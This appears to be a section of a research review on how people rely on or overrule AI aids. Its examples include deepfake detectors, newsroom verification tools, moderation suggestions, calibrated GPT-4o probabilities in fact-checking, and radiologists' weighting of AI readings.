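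Shykula and colleagues then tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real video. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector reached 69.7%, and one that had scored 94.3% on an older benchmark fell to 49.8%.

These averages hide large differences between generators. People caught only 25.2% of the fakes that LTX 2.3 made from a starting image, about the same as the 24.0% of real videos they wrongly called fake, so they could hardly tell these clips from real footage. Three of the detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on the same clips. The reverse happened with Grok Imagine, where people caught 76.5% of the fakes and most detectors scored below 50%. People usually don't know which generator made a video, but they would need to know this to decide whether to trust a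 detector over their own eyes.

Retraining a detector helps, but its effects are unpredictable. When Shykula and colleagues trained the best detector on clips from a single recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine but fell from 86.5% to 67.0% on the LTX clips that people could not recognise. Training it on LTX clips instead lowered its average score across all generators.

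### When an investigator and a detector disagree

In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) had two investigators with law-enforcement experience try six free tools on 250 images. Three of the tools are classifiers that return a verdict and a confidence score. Before anyone ran the classifiers, one investigator judged their 150 test images by eye, using only zoom, and got 94% right. The classifiers correctly identified more than 90% of the real images but only 48% to 70% of the fakes. All three missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes video avatars.

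Rettinger and colleagues emphasise that the investigator was right in most disagreements. But when two judges of unequal accuracy choose between two answers, the better one will win most disagreements anyway. If the investigator is right with probability *h* and the tool with probability *t*, and their errors are unrelated, the investigator's share of correct disagreements is:

h(1 − t) ÷ [h(1 − t) + t(1 − h)]

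| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of images with disagreement | Investigator right in disagreements | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceOnLive | 79% | 23% | 83% | 81% |
| Bitmind | 68% | 34% | 88% | 88% |
| DecopyAI | 66% | 36% | 89% | 89% |

The formula reproduces the results almost exactly, so they reflect the gap in accuracy between investigator and tool and are not evidence of any special skill in resolving conflicts. If the tool were right 97% of the time, the same investigator would be right in only about a third of disagreements. The formula also explains why investigator and tool were right 97% of the time when they agreed.

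The 94% comes from one investigator, who relied on mismatched irises, teeth without gaps, weapons with missing parts and floating accessories. Many of the fakes came from older generators, and the low human scores in DF26 suggest that newer ones may leave fewer such mistakes.

The other three tools highlight suspicious areas of an image and leave the verdict to the user. Here the investigator's answer did depend on the tool, and accuracy was lower, at 69% to 78% on a separate set of 100 images. With one of the tools, InVID & WeVerify, the investigator called 23 of 37 real photographs fake. In one case, several of its analyses had highlighted the same area because a brightly coloured object stood out against the background. Nobody judged these 100 images without the tools, so it is unclear how much of the error the tools caused.

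### What analysts ask for and what training changes

Intelligence analysts face the same choice between trusting their own eyes and trusting a tool. Matthew Wright of Rochester Institute of Technology and colleagues studied what 30 US analysts and 35 journalists need from deepfake detectors. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk, CSIRO's *Towards an All in One Media Forensics Tool*, they need reliable tools that explain their results, and a single tool that combines the different analyses would serve them best. For *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems*, Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts in several sectors, who shared a concern about tools that give no reasons for their results.

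Their concern is justified, since Rettinger and colleagues found that classifiers' confidence scores could stay high when the verdict was wrong. But given what Romeo and Conti's review found about explanations, wanting them is weak evidence that they would improve decisions.

Another approach is to train analysts to spot AI-generated images themselves. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts on 40 images before and 40 after a 30-minute session with an expert. The session covered five kinds of clue: impossible anatomy, a waxy or over-polished style, objects that could not work, inconsistent light or perspective, and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. Half the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other first, so the researchers could compare accuracy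 on the same images with and without training.

Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points. The gain of about 4 points on generated images could be due to chance. Earlier courses had tended to make people suspicious of all images, so they caught more fakes but rejected more real pictures. Before the training, these analysts recognised 78% of generated images but only 67% of real ones, the opposite weakness to that of the viewers in DF26. The trainer had also shown them real photographs with compression and focus flaws so that they would not take every flaw as a sign of AI.

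The test came straight after the session, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The analysts also had no detector. Such training might help them notice when a detector is wrong, or make them too ready to overrule a good one.

### Why one expert follows the machine and another does better without it

Rettinger's investigator recorded an answer before any classifier ran, whereas the fingerprint examiner sees a ranked list from the start and so judges every candidate knowing its rank.

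A ranked list also gives the examiner no verdict to disagree with, so a reminder to think critically about the software's verdict would not help much. If a classifier labels a face real and the irises don't match, the investigator can see the conflict. An examiner who excludes the fifteenth candidate after a glance sees no conflict, because the list didn't label that candidate a non-match. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, because the examiner never looks closely enough to find contrary evidence.

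The investigator's check was also more independent of the machine than the examiner's can be. The investigator looked for anatomical and mechanical mistakes that the classifiers apparently missed. The examiner assesses how closely a candidate resembles the mark, which is also how AFIS selects candidates, so a lookalike that AFIS ranks highly has a good chance of fooling the examiner.

Finally, the investigator was far more accurate than the classifiers, whereas AFIS can search millions of prints in seconds, which no examiner could do, and usually ranks a match first. An examiner who ignores a good ranking could therefore miss a match, while ignoring a weak classifier does little harm. But the investigator never saw a classifier's verdict before answering, so the comparison does not show whether the same person would have kept to a correct judgement with a confident, wrong score already on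 the screen.

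## Journalists and content moderators shown an AI verdict

News editors and content moderators usually have less time per item than forensic examiners, and the software often gives them a verdict instead of a list of candidates. Journalists can choose whether and when to consult a detector, but moderators mostly can't, because the software has often flagged the post before they see it.

### When reporters open the detector

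In *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Saniat Javid Sohrawardi and colleagues put 24 US journalists through breaking-news scenarios in the style of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The journalists decided how to check a video and whether to publish. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for newsrooms.

Scott Morgan, the first reporter to try an early version of the game, described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. In the first scenario, Elon Musk's verified Twitter account announces that Musk is leaving Tesla. Morgan could phone the company, look up the named successor, or press a button to publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. Tesla's press contact was unavailable, an acquaintance at the company knew nothing, and the successor's account had posted only once. The announcement had reached 3,000 views in 15 minutes.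 Morgan rightly held the story back, but the false report spread and Tesla's shares fell 5% before a new post said that someone had hacked the account.

In the main study, journalists tried traditional methods first, such as calling established sources. They tended to open the detector after running into obstacles, including a lack of time, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They also checked videos more thoroughly when the social or political stakes were high. Sohrawardi later repeated the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and explicit suspicions about the video affected how journalists used the tool, and automation bias and confirmation bias appeared.

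If reporters use the detector mainly when other checks have failed, they see its verdict when they have the least evidence to compare it with. The riskiest case is probably a story of modest importance close to a deadline, because reporters don't take the extra care with it that they would with a major story.

A few journalists relied on the detector too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. Some added confidence is reasonable when the two agree. Suppose a reporter's first impression is right 70% of the time, the detector is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62 of 100 videos and both be right on 56 of those, or about 90%. But both will be wrong on the other six, and the reporter may not make the phone call that would have revealed the error. If the errors are related, for instance because poor lighting misleads both the reporter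 and the software, agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

Morgan's later scenarios show how hard it is for an observer to tell whether the detector influenced a judgment. The detector rated two more videos, of Anthony Fauci and of Joe Biden's former campaign manager, as probably fake. Morgan judged both correctly but already thought the circumstances looked wrong, so the detector may have made no difference.

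The evidence from these exercises is qualitative. They had no comparison group without a detector, so we can't use them to estimate a rate of over-reliance. Players also expected a trick. Morgan admitted that it was easier to be suspicious in a game, which suggests that journalists in real newsrooms may believe more of what they see.

Verification software is already common. The Verification Plugin, a browser extension, has more than 140,000 active users, according to *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026). The plugin's newer assistant, which journalists and fact-checkers helped design, runs several checks on a web page at once, including one for machine-written text. Seeing several results together gives a reporter more evidence, but also more chances to find a result that fits a first impression.

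### When software casts doubt on a real photograph

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Gavilan, summarising a report by *The Guardian* in *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*, writes that AI tools rejected photographs of graves in Minab as manipulated or not real, and that experts and investigators on the ground later confirmed the photographs were authentic. Gavilan does not name the tools, so it is unclear whether they were purpose-built detectors or general chatbots.

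Alimardani and Rigot argue that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented events. A detector's false alarm can have the same effect without anyone making a fake. Newsrooms are also less likely to learn from a false alarm than from publishing a fake, which somebody will probably expose. When an editor drops a real photograph, readers never see it and can't complain.

Full Fact (2026) documented a similar failure in October 2026, when it found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Politicians have an interest in saying their pictures are real, and Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real". The label is also hard for an editor to use, because it covers both invented scenes and real photographs that someone has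 retouched.

AI tools may mistake fake images for real ones more often than the reverse. *The New York Times* tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in February 2026 and, by Gavilan's account, found them better at confirming real images than at catching fakes. The three classifiers that Rettinger and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, describes a Reuters test of a Meta tool that looks for a hidden watermark. The tool recognised all 40 images the reporters made with Meta's generator, but only 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to a half or a third of their size. Meta had said that the watermark would survive cropping. A negative result from such a tool also doesn't rule out that another company's generator made the image. An editor who takes "no watermark found" to mean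 "real" makes an error of omission.

### From flag to queue to decision

A post can enter moderation when software filters it before publication or when a user reports it afterwards, as Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. Either way, the post gets a flag with a suspected violation, such as hate speech. The flag helps determine which queue the post joins, how soon a moderator looks at it and which rule the moderator has in mind when opening it. The moderator then decides what happens to the post.

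A mistake in the flag can therefore affect the outcome before any moderator makes a judgement. If a user reports a threat as an insult, the report may wait in the wrong queue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires users' reports of illegal content to include a link, the user's identity, a statement of good faith and a substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal.

Moderators working through a queue also get one-sided feedback about the software. They see the harmless posts it flagged but not the harmful posts it missed. They can therefore lose patience with a tool that raises many false alarms and overestimate one that raises few but misses many harmful posts.

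Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) include an anecdote in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* about a model they once used to report toxic comments to the moderators of a Reddit community. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. The moderators were doing their usual work, and they rejected the AI instead of deferring to it. The controlled experiments below all used lay participants, so their numbers may not hold for professionals.

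### One suggested category, or arguments about several

Sekwenz and colleagues tested AI help with the first step, the user's report. They recruited 450 people in Germany from an online panel and showed each person 12 posts on a mock social network. Ten posts were harmless and two were illegal under German law. The two illegal posts were variants of the same case, which involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or drug sales. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post violated and explain their choice.

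The study had three groups of 150 participants. The first had no AI help. For the second, the AI highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. For the third, it gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, it favoured the same incorrect provision in both formats. In the version with arguments, it did this by giving stronger arguments for that provision than for the others.

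| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments about several provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.7-point difference when it was right could be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to show that the formats are equally good.

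Because both illegal posts came from the same case, differences in difficulty probably explain little of the fall from 86.7% to 46.0%. But the tests of accuracy compare only the two groups with AI help, so they don't measure the fall against an unassisted baseline.

The experimenters used three types of wrong suggestion. For a post that incites hatred, a near miss might be incitement to crime, an overly broad suggestion might be insult, and an irrelevant one might be data forgery. Sekwenz and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In the last column, a figure above 1 means people did better with arguments than with one suggestion. The last two figures in that column come from multiplying the reported ratios.

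| Type of AI error | Odds of a correct answer with one suggestion, compared with a near miss | Odds with arguments, compared with one suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 | 11.0 |
| Too broad | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Irrelevant | 10.3 | 0.8 |

Near misses misled people most, and the arguments helped most with them. People rejected irrelevant suggestions fairly well without the arguments. The paper states that the arguments helped with all three types of error, but its ratios imply little or no benefit for irrelevant suggestions. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 27.7 for near misses.

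It is less clear why the arguments helped. One format highlighted an answer, and the other gave arguments instead. Many of the less relevant provisions came with only minimal or placeholder arguments, and just removing the highlighted answer might have produced much of the benefit.

The participants' own explanations don't settle this. Independent coders found no reliable difference in the quality of the explanations between any two of the three groups, even though the paper's abstract states that a single suggestion can make explanations worse. If the arguments had made people reason more carefully about the law, one might expect better explanations. But the form required everyone to mark the legal elements of the offence, which could have raised the quality in all three groups.

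Choosing a better category did not lead to milder action either. When the AI's suggestion was too broad, 91.7% of people shown arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of people shown one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also can't show much about over-reporting, because the researchers excluded participants who reported harmless posts.

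Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If participants' habits stayed the same, showing one suggestion would produce more correct choices than showing arguments only if the AI classified more than roughly 86% of illegal posts correctly. At 86%, people would choose correctly about 81% of the time in either format, so the platform would do better to use the AI's category directly. People shown arguments would be more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time. These figures are extrapolated from an experiment in which each person saw the AI give one right answer and one wrong one.

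### AI advice in disputes without a clear answer

Many moderation decisions have no agreed correct answer. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias without one, using 100 real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and extra versions of each. In one dispute, a customer complains that a new bakery limits how many people can come in and makes them pay separately. The merchant answers that the opening drew a large crowd and that separate payment gives customers bigger discounts.

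Each new version kept the core facts but changed one feature. Most changes added something to one side's statement, such as an appeal to platform rules, a link that led nowhere, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical jargon or irrelevant padding. If people supported the merchant more after such an addition, the researchers counted the shift as a bias.

The 50 participants were ordinary users of such platforms, with an average age of 26. None took part as a professional moderator, but Dianping asks its users to vote on disputes like these, so lay participants are a better match here than in most moderation experiments. Half judged 70 disputes without help. The other half also saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, but that the researchers had written from the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's voters.

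Without advice, participants supported the merchant more often when a statement included appeals to rules, threats, mentions of compensation, jargon or extra length. It often made little difference which side's statement included them. Mentions of compensation raised the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points. Interviewed participants saw a merchant's offer as a sign of sincerity but a consumer's request for a discount as opportunism.

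The supposed AI advice weakened four of these five biases. The share of judgements in favour of the consumer was higher with advice than without it, by 12.1 percentage points in disputes with a threat and 6.4 points in disputes with compensation. One participant said the advice pointed to flaws in both sides' logic, which made the professional terms less persuasive.

When statements appealed to rules, support for the merchant was instead 8.3 points higher with advice than without it. An empty link in a statement also made participants with advice more favourable to the merchant, but had no significant effect on those without it. One participant found the citations more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although the AI had not verified anything. The participant had taken the lack of an objection from the AI as approval, which is a form of automation bias.

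The evidence for this new bias is weaker than for the others. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not by themselves show that the groups differ. The paper also reports the same test statistic (4.375) for the empty links as for two other results, and it doesn't fit the effect size reported for the empty links. The reported p-value of 0.003 does fit that effect size, and would remain significant after correction for ten comparisons.

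Suggestions that criticised the opposing side's statement moved about 9.5 points of support to the consumer, but suggestions that only gave reasons in favour of one side had no significant effect. Participants said the favourable reasons resembled what they already thought, while the critical ones showed them problems they had missed.

Some of the shifts that Li and colleagues call biases may be sensible, since a merchant who offers a refund has given voters a real reason to be more sympathetic. The experiment also can't show whether people would have resisted bad advice, because the advice came from human voters' verdicts and was never deliberately wrong.

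### Letting people decide in advance when to trust a model

A platform can ask people beforehand which of an AI's verdicts to accept, instead of showing them its view of every post. Lai and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 under the name conditional delegation. People chose keywords to identify comments on which they trusted a toxicity model. If a comment contained one of them and the model predicted it was toxic, the software would act on the prediction. All other comments would go to manual review or another method.

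Suppose the model flags 100 comments, of which 60 are toxic. Thirty of the flagged comments contain a particular slur, and 27 of those are toxic. If moderators let the model act only on these 30, its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) rises from 60% to 90%. The other 70 flagged comments still need another form of review.

The 240 participants, all online crowdworkers, wrote a little over ten rules each. Half worked with comments from the kind of data the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, which were unlike that data. Some participants in each half worked without the model, writing plain keyword rules that would report every comment containing the word.

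In both halves, participants' rules made the model more precise than it was alone. On the familiar data, combining the rules with the model was also more precise than using plain keyword rules. On the Reddit comments, the plain keyword rules did better than the combination. Participants had found cases where the model was more reliable than usual, but still not reliable enough to be worth using.

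Some participants also saw a list of the words the model used most often to identify toxicity. These participants wrote rules faster, but their rules overlapped much more with the list. The rules are supposed to be a human check on the model, which is weaker if people take them from the model's list.

Lai and colleagues expected experienced moderators to write better rules than crowdworkers because moderators know their communities, but did not test this. Unlike individual review, delegation lets one bad rule repeat the same mistake on every matching comment, and the software acts before a moderator sees any of them. The method also needs a recognisable feature that separates the posts on which the model is reliable from the rest. A slur can sometimes serve as that feature, but a sarcastic comment or a veiled threat may contain no such word.

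## Fact-checking experiments in which people discount a correct AI

People in the moderation experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues lost accuracy by accepting wrong suggestions, but people can also lose accuracy by overruling an AI that is right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this second problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using a large fact-checking experiment they ran in 2024. The latest version of the paper is from August 2026.

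### A calibrated probability beside every statement

Participants judged whether short statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database in which 65.4% of the usable statements were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without web access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false, compared the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false", and calibrated the resulting scores against the known answers.

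In the first stage, 1,501 US adults from an online panel each made 30 judgements, for a total of 45,030. Each screen showed a statement, the AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own probability. Participants saw the correct answer after every judgement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances of winning $20. The researchers also tested whether they understood what a calibrated probability was. These conditions are better for learning to use an AI sensibly than the ones most reviewers have.

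Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly. They would have scored 73.3% by always following the AI, so on average their own work barely improved accuracy.

### Accuracy at each level of AI confidence

The average hides a pattern that becomes visible when accuracy is plotted against the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues define:

V(x) = the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI's displayed probability that it is true is x

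The natural comparison is max(x, 1 − x), the accuracy of someone who always follows the AI. If x is 0.2, the follower answers "false" and is right 80% of the time. A person who used the AI perfectly would never do worse than the follower, because they could choose to follow it too.

Participants were less accurate than someone who always followed the AI would have been whenever x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. In those ranges, they must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When the AI was unsure, they did better than they would have by following it. At x = 0.5, their accuracy, V(x), was 0.62, compared with 0.5 for always following the AI.

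The second stage of the experiment shows how large the loss was. In one condition, the statements fell into three groups, and people saw only the average probability for a statement's group. The same people also judged other statements without the AI, which provides a baseline for each group.

| Displayed probability that the statement is true | People without AI | People with AI | Always following the AI |
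|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | about 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 74% | 78% | 81% |

People relied on the AI less than they should have. On statements rated 24%, it raised their accuracy by 12 points, and following it completely would have added another three points.

### Less checking when the AI was confident

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. Some of this reduction is sensible, since a search is less likely to change the answer when a calibrated AI gives a nearly certain rating.

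Averaged over all statements, the effect was smaller. In the second stage, people spent about 48 seconds per statement without the AI and 45 seconds with it. They reported using outside sources for 69% of statements without the AI and 63% with it. Most of the time saved was on confident ratings. People saved seven seconds when the AI's probability was above 75% and one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

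Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to people's own evidence. The harm was clearest for statements that the AI rated below 25%, where the share that people would have got right from their own evidence alone fell by 2.7 points. Reduced effort can do more harm in other settings. They cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort so much that people did better overall with a less precise one.

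Participants checked the AI's confident ratings less but still overruled them too often. They had gathered less evidence on those statements, so extra evidence cannot explain why they overruled the AI.

### Five ways to divide the work

If people do worse than the AI on its confident ratings and better on its uncertain ones, an obvious remedy is confidence-based routing, which accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends the remaining items to people. The second stage tested two versions of this and three arrangements in which people decided every item. About 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement. The table also includes the score for the AI alone.

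| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
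| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |

The best arrangement scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone, so people contributed something. It also scored 2.6 points higher than people who saw the AI's probability for every statement, solely because people no longer judged the statements on which the AI was confident.

People gained surprisingly little from seeing the AI's probability on the cases left to them, and the 0.2-point difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. The probabilities helped so little because V is nearly flat in the middle. People were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave 50%, and only 67% to 69% of the time at the edges of the range left to them. Whether the screen showed 45% or 60%, they had to rely mainly on their own research. People who didn't see individual probabilities knew only that 57% of the remaining statements were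 true. The first stage had predicted that they would get about 64% of these right, and that showing exact probabilities would add only 0.3 points to the accuracy of the whole system.

Asking people about every statement and combining their answers with the AI's using a statistical formula would not have helped much either. The best formula the researchers could fit reached 75.3%.

When a person must make every decision, it is worth showing them the AI's probability, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points over no help. Three levels of probability worked as well as exact figures. The top two rows depend on a well-calibrated AI and on neutral statements that few people have strong feelings about. They also depend on the AI being about as limited as GPT-4o, because for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the researchers project that routing would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points.

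### Overrating oneself or distrusting the AI

People could have underused the AI because they undervalued it or because they overvalued their own evidence. V cannot distinguish between these explanations because a true-or-false decision depends on the relative weight of the two sources. Doubling the weight of one's own evidence has much the same effect as halving the weight of the AI's.

The probabilities that first-stage participants reported suggest overconfidence. Statements they rated as definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they rated as definitely true were false 16% of the time. These figures do not show how much of the lost accuracy overconfidence caused.

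Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how good people's own evidence was from the answers they gave without the AI. For example, if statements that people rated at 90% were true 75% of the time, the evidence behind a 90% rating was treated as 75%. Then, for people who saw the AI's probability, they grouped statements with the same AI probability and matched the distribution of people's evidence to the distribution of their final answers, so that the strongest tenth of the evidence corresponded to the highest tenth of the answers. They also adjusted for the reduced effort. This gives an estimate of what a person with given evidence would answer at each AI probability, which can be compared with the answer that the two sources together justify.

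People gave far too much weight to their own evidence and only slightly too little to the AI's probability. Correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. Using both sources perfectly would raise it by 2.2 points.

A simple model expresses the same finding as two weights:

odds of the final answer = (odds from the AI)^b × (odds from one's own evidence)^c

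If the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. The estimates for these participants were b = 0.8 for the AI's rating and c = 1.6 for their own evidence. Suppose the AI rates a statement 70% likely to be true (odds of 7 to 3), while a participant's own evidence suggests 35% (odds of 7 to 13). Multiplying the odds gives 49 to 39, or 56%, so the participant should side with the AI. With the estimated weights, the combined probability is 42%, so the participant overrules the AI.

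This explanation depends on the slider answers matching what people actually believed. Suppose people gave their own evidence the correct weight of 1 and the AI only 0.5, but then exaggerated every answer by multiplying the log odds by 1.6. The estimated weights would again be 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI, although the real fault would be distrust of the AI. The $20 prize gave participants a reason not to exaggerate, but it is hard to know how much they thought about it.

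### Why radiologists got a different diagnosis

In an experiment that predates the fact-checking one, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' readings on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did.

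The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88, which is close to correct, but gave the AI a weight of only 0.26. In the example above, they would also arrive at 42% and overrule the AI, but they would do so because they distrusted the AI. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals tend to know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the two experiments also differ in task and method.

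The radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, which distrust alone cannot explain. Someone who gives good advice too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so they should not end up less accurate than without it. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with a second mistake, correlation neglect, fitted the radiologists' answers best. In that model, radiologists treat the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

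In a hypothetical case, 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI gives 30%, which looks like further evidence of disease because it is three times the base rate. Even with a weight of 0.26, it would raise the radiologist's estimate to about 59%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow and found it less suspicious, the estimate should have gone down. The researchers estimate that a radiologist who ignored this overlap in evidence would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments.

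Overlap between the AI's judgments and people's own probably mattered less in the fact-checking experiment. The correlation between the AI's probabilities and people's unaided answers was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, perhaps because people could search the web and GPT-4o could not.

### Lies, fake faces and AI-written news

In deception detection, people may also resist the AI because accepting its verdict can mean calling someone a liar. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful. The AI was right 54% of the time for half the participants and 89% of the time for the other half.

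When the AI rated an account as deceptive, participants' answers were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's rating on the 100-point scale, but when it rated an account as truthful, their answers were only 5.3 points closer to "deceptive". The first gap also grew as the AI became more confident that an account was deceptive, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations. But some of that growth would occur even if participants were no more reluctant to follow confident ratings. A participant who always went half as far from the midpoint as the AI would differ from it by 5 points when its rating was 10 points from the midpoint and by 20 points when its rating was 40 points away.

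At ranking truthful accounts above deceptive ones, participants with the better AI had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. A general reluctance to accuse people would not explain this loss of accuracy, because it would have moved every score towards "truthful" without changing their order, leaving the AUROC unchanged. Participants must also have reordered the accounts, on balance for the worse. With the weaker AI, they had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for that AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

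Loconte and colleagues suggest that people deviate from the AI because they normally assume that others are honest, may hesitate to make a false accusation, and overrate their ability to spot lies. Consistent with the last explanation, participants who thought they were better than the AI deviated from it more (a correlation of 0.34). Nobody judged the accounts without the AI, so the experiment does not show how much the better AI helped.

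Distrust does not always stop people from following an AI. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 400 people to judge whether photographs of faces were real or synthetic, and 390 gave valid responses. Each person used two supposed detectors and was told that one wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. Both actually gave the right label exactly half the time, so their labels carried no information.

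Participants followed "synthetic" labels 53% to 63% of the time, depending on the detector and on whether they had first read about the harms of deepfakes. They followed "real" labels 67% to 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take the absence of a warning as a sign that an image is real. A simpler possibility is that participants tended to call faces real whatever the label.

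The labels were worthless but still influenced people's answers. For the detector with the 3% error rate, participants who had not read about the harms judged 67% of the faces labelled "real" to be real, but only 41% of those labelled "synthetic", a difference of 26 percentage points. In the other conditions the difference was between 27 and 35 points. Yet average trust in the two detectors was only 3.62 and 3.75 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint, and people's trust did not predict how often they followed the labels. Skitka's students had likewise underrated an automated aid while following many of its wrong instructions.

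Whether people discount advice also depends on whom they think it comes from. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, last revised in 2026, gave 87 students in Osaka 30 Japanese news articles. Some were written by people, some by an older AI model (GPT-2), and some partly by each. Students estimated how much of each article a person had written, received another estimate as advice, and answered again. The weight of advice measures how far they moved:

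weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Students gave advice from ChatGPT (using GPT-4) a weight of 0.592 and advice from fellow students a weight of 0.326. In further sessions in 2025, 133 other students gave advice from linguists a weight of 0.551, advice from ChatGPT 0.505, and advice from students in the earlier sessions 0.322.

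These differences had little to do with the quality of the advice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, ChatGPT's advice in the main experiment scored 0.721, the fellow students' advice 0.719, and the linguists' advice 0.692, though the linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate. Students' own first answers scored about 0.71. When two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them is a good rule, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the students gave ChatGPT's advice about the right weight and their peers' advice too little.

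### How people can discount an AI and still adopt its errors

The same person can both under-rely and over-rely on an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) observed this mixture in 377 participants who judged whether people in photographs were over or under 21. Participants gave a probability, saw which answer the AI rated more likely, and could then revise their probability. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

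The AI was right 76.3% of the time, but participants' accuracy rose only from 61.8% to 66.2% with its help, so they missed most of the gain they would have made by following it. When the AI disagreed with participants who were almost sure that someone was under 21, their average probability that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 31.8%, and when it disagreed with those who were almost sure that someone was over 21, that probability fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. When the AI confirmed a firm opinion, their estimates hardly changed. The pattern was similar whether the AI was right or wrong, and telling half the participants how accurate it was made little difference.

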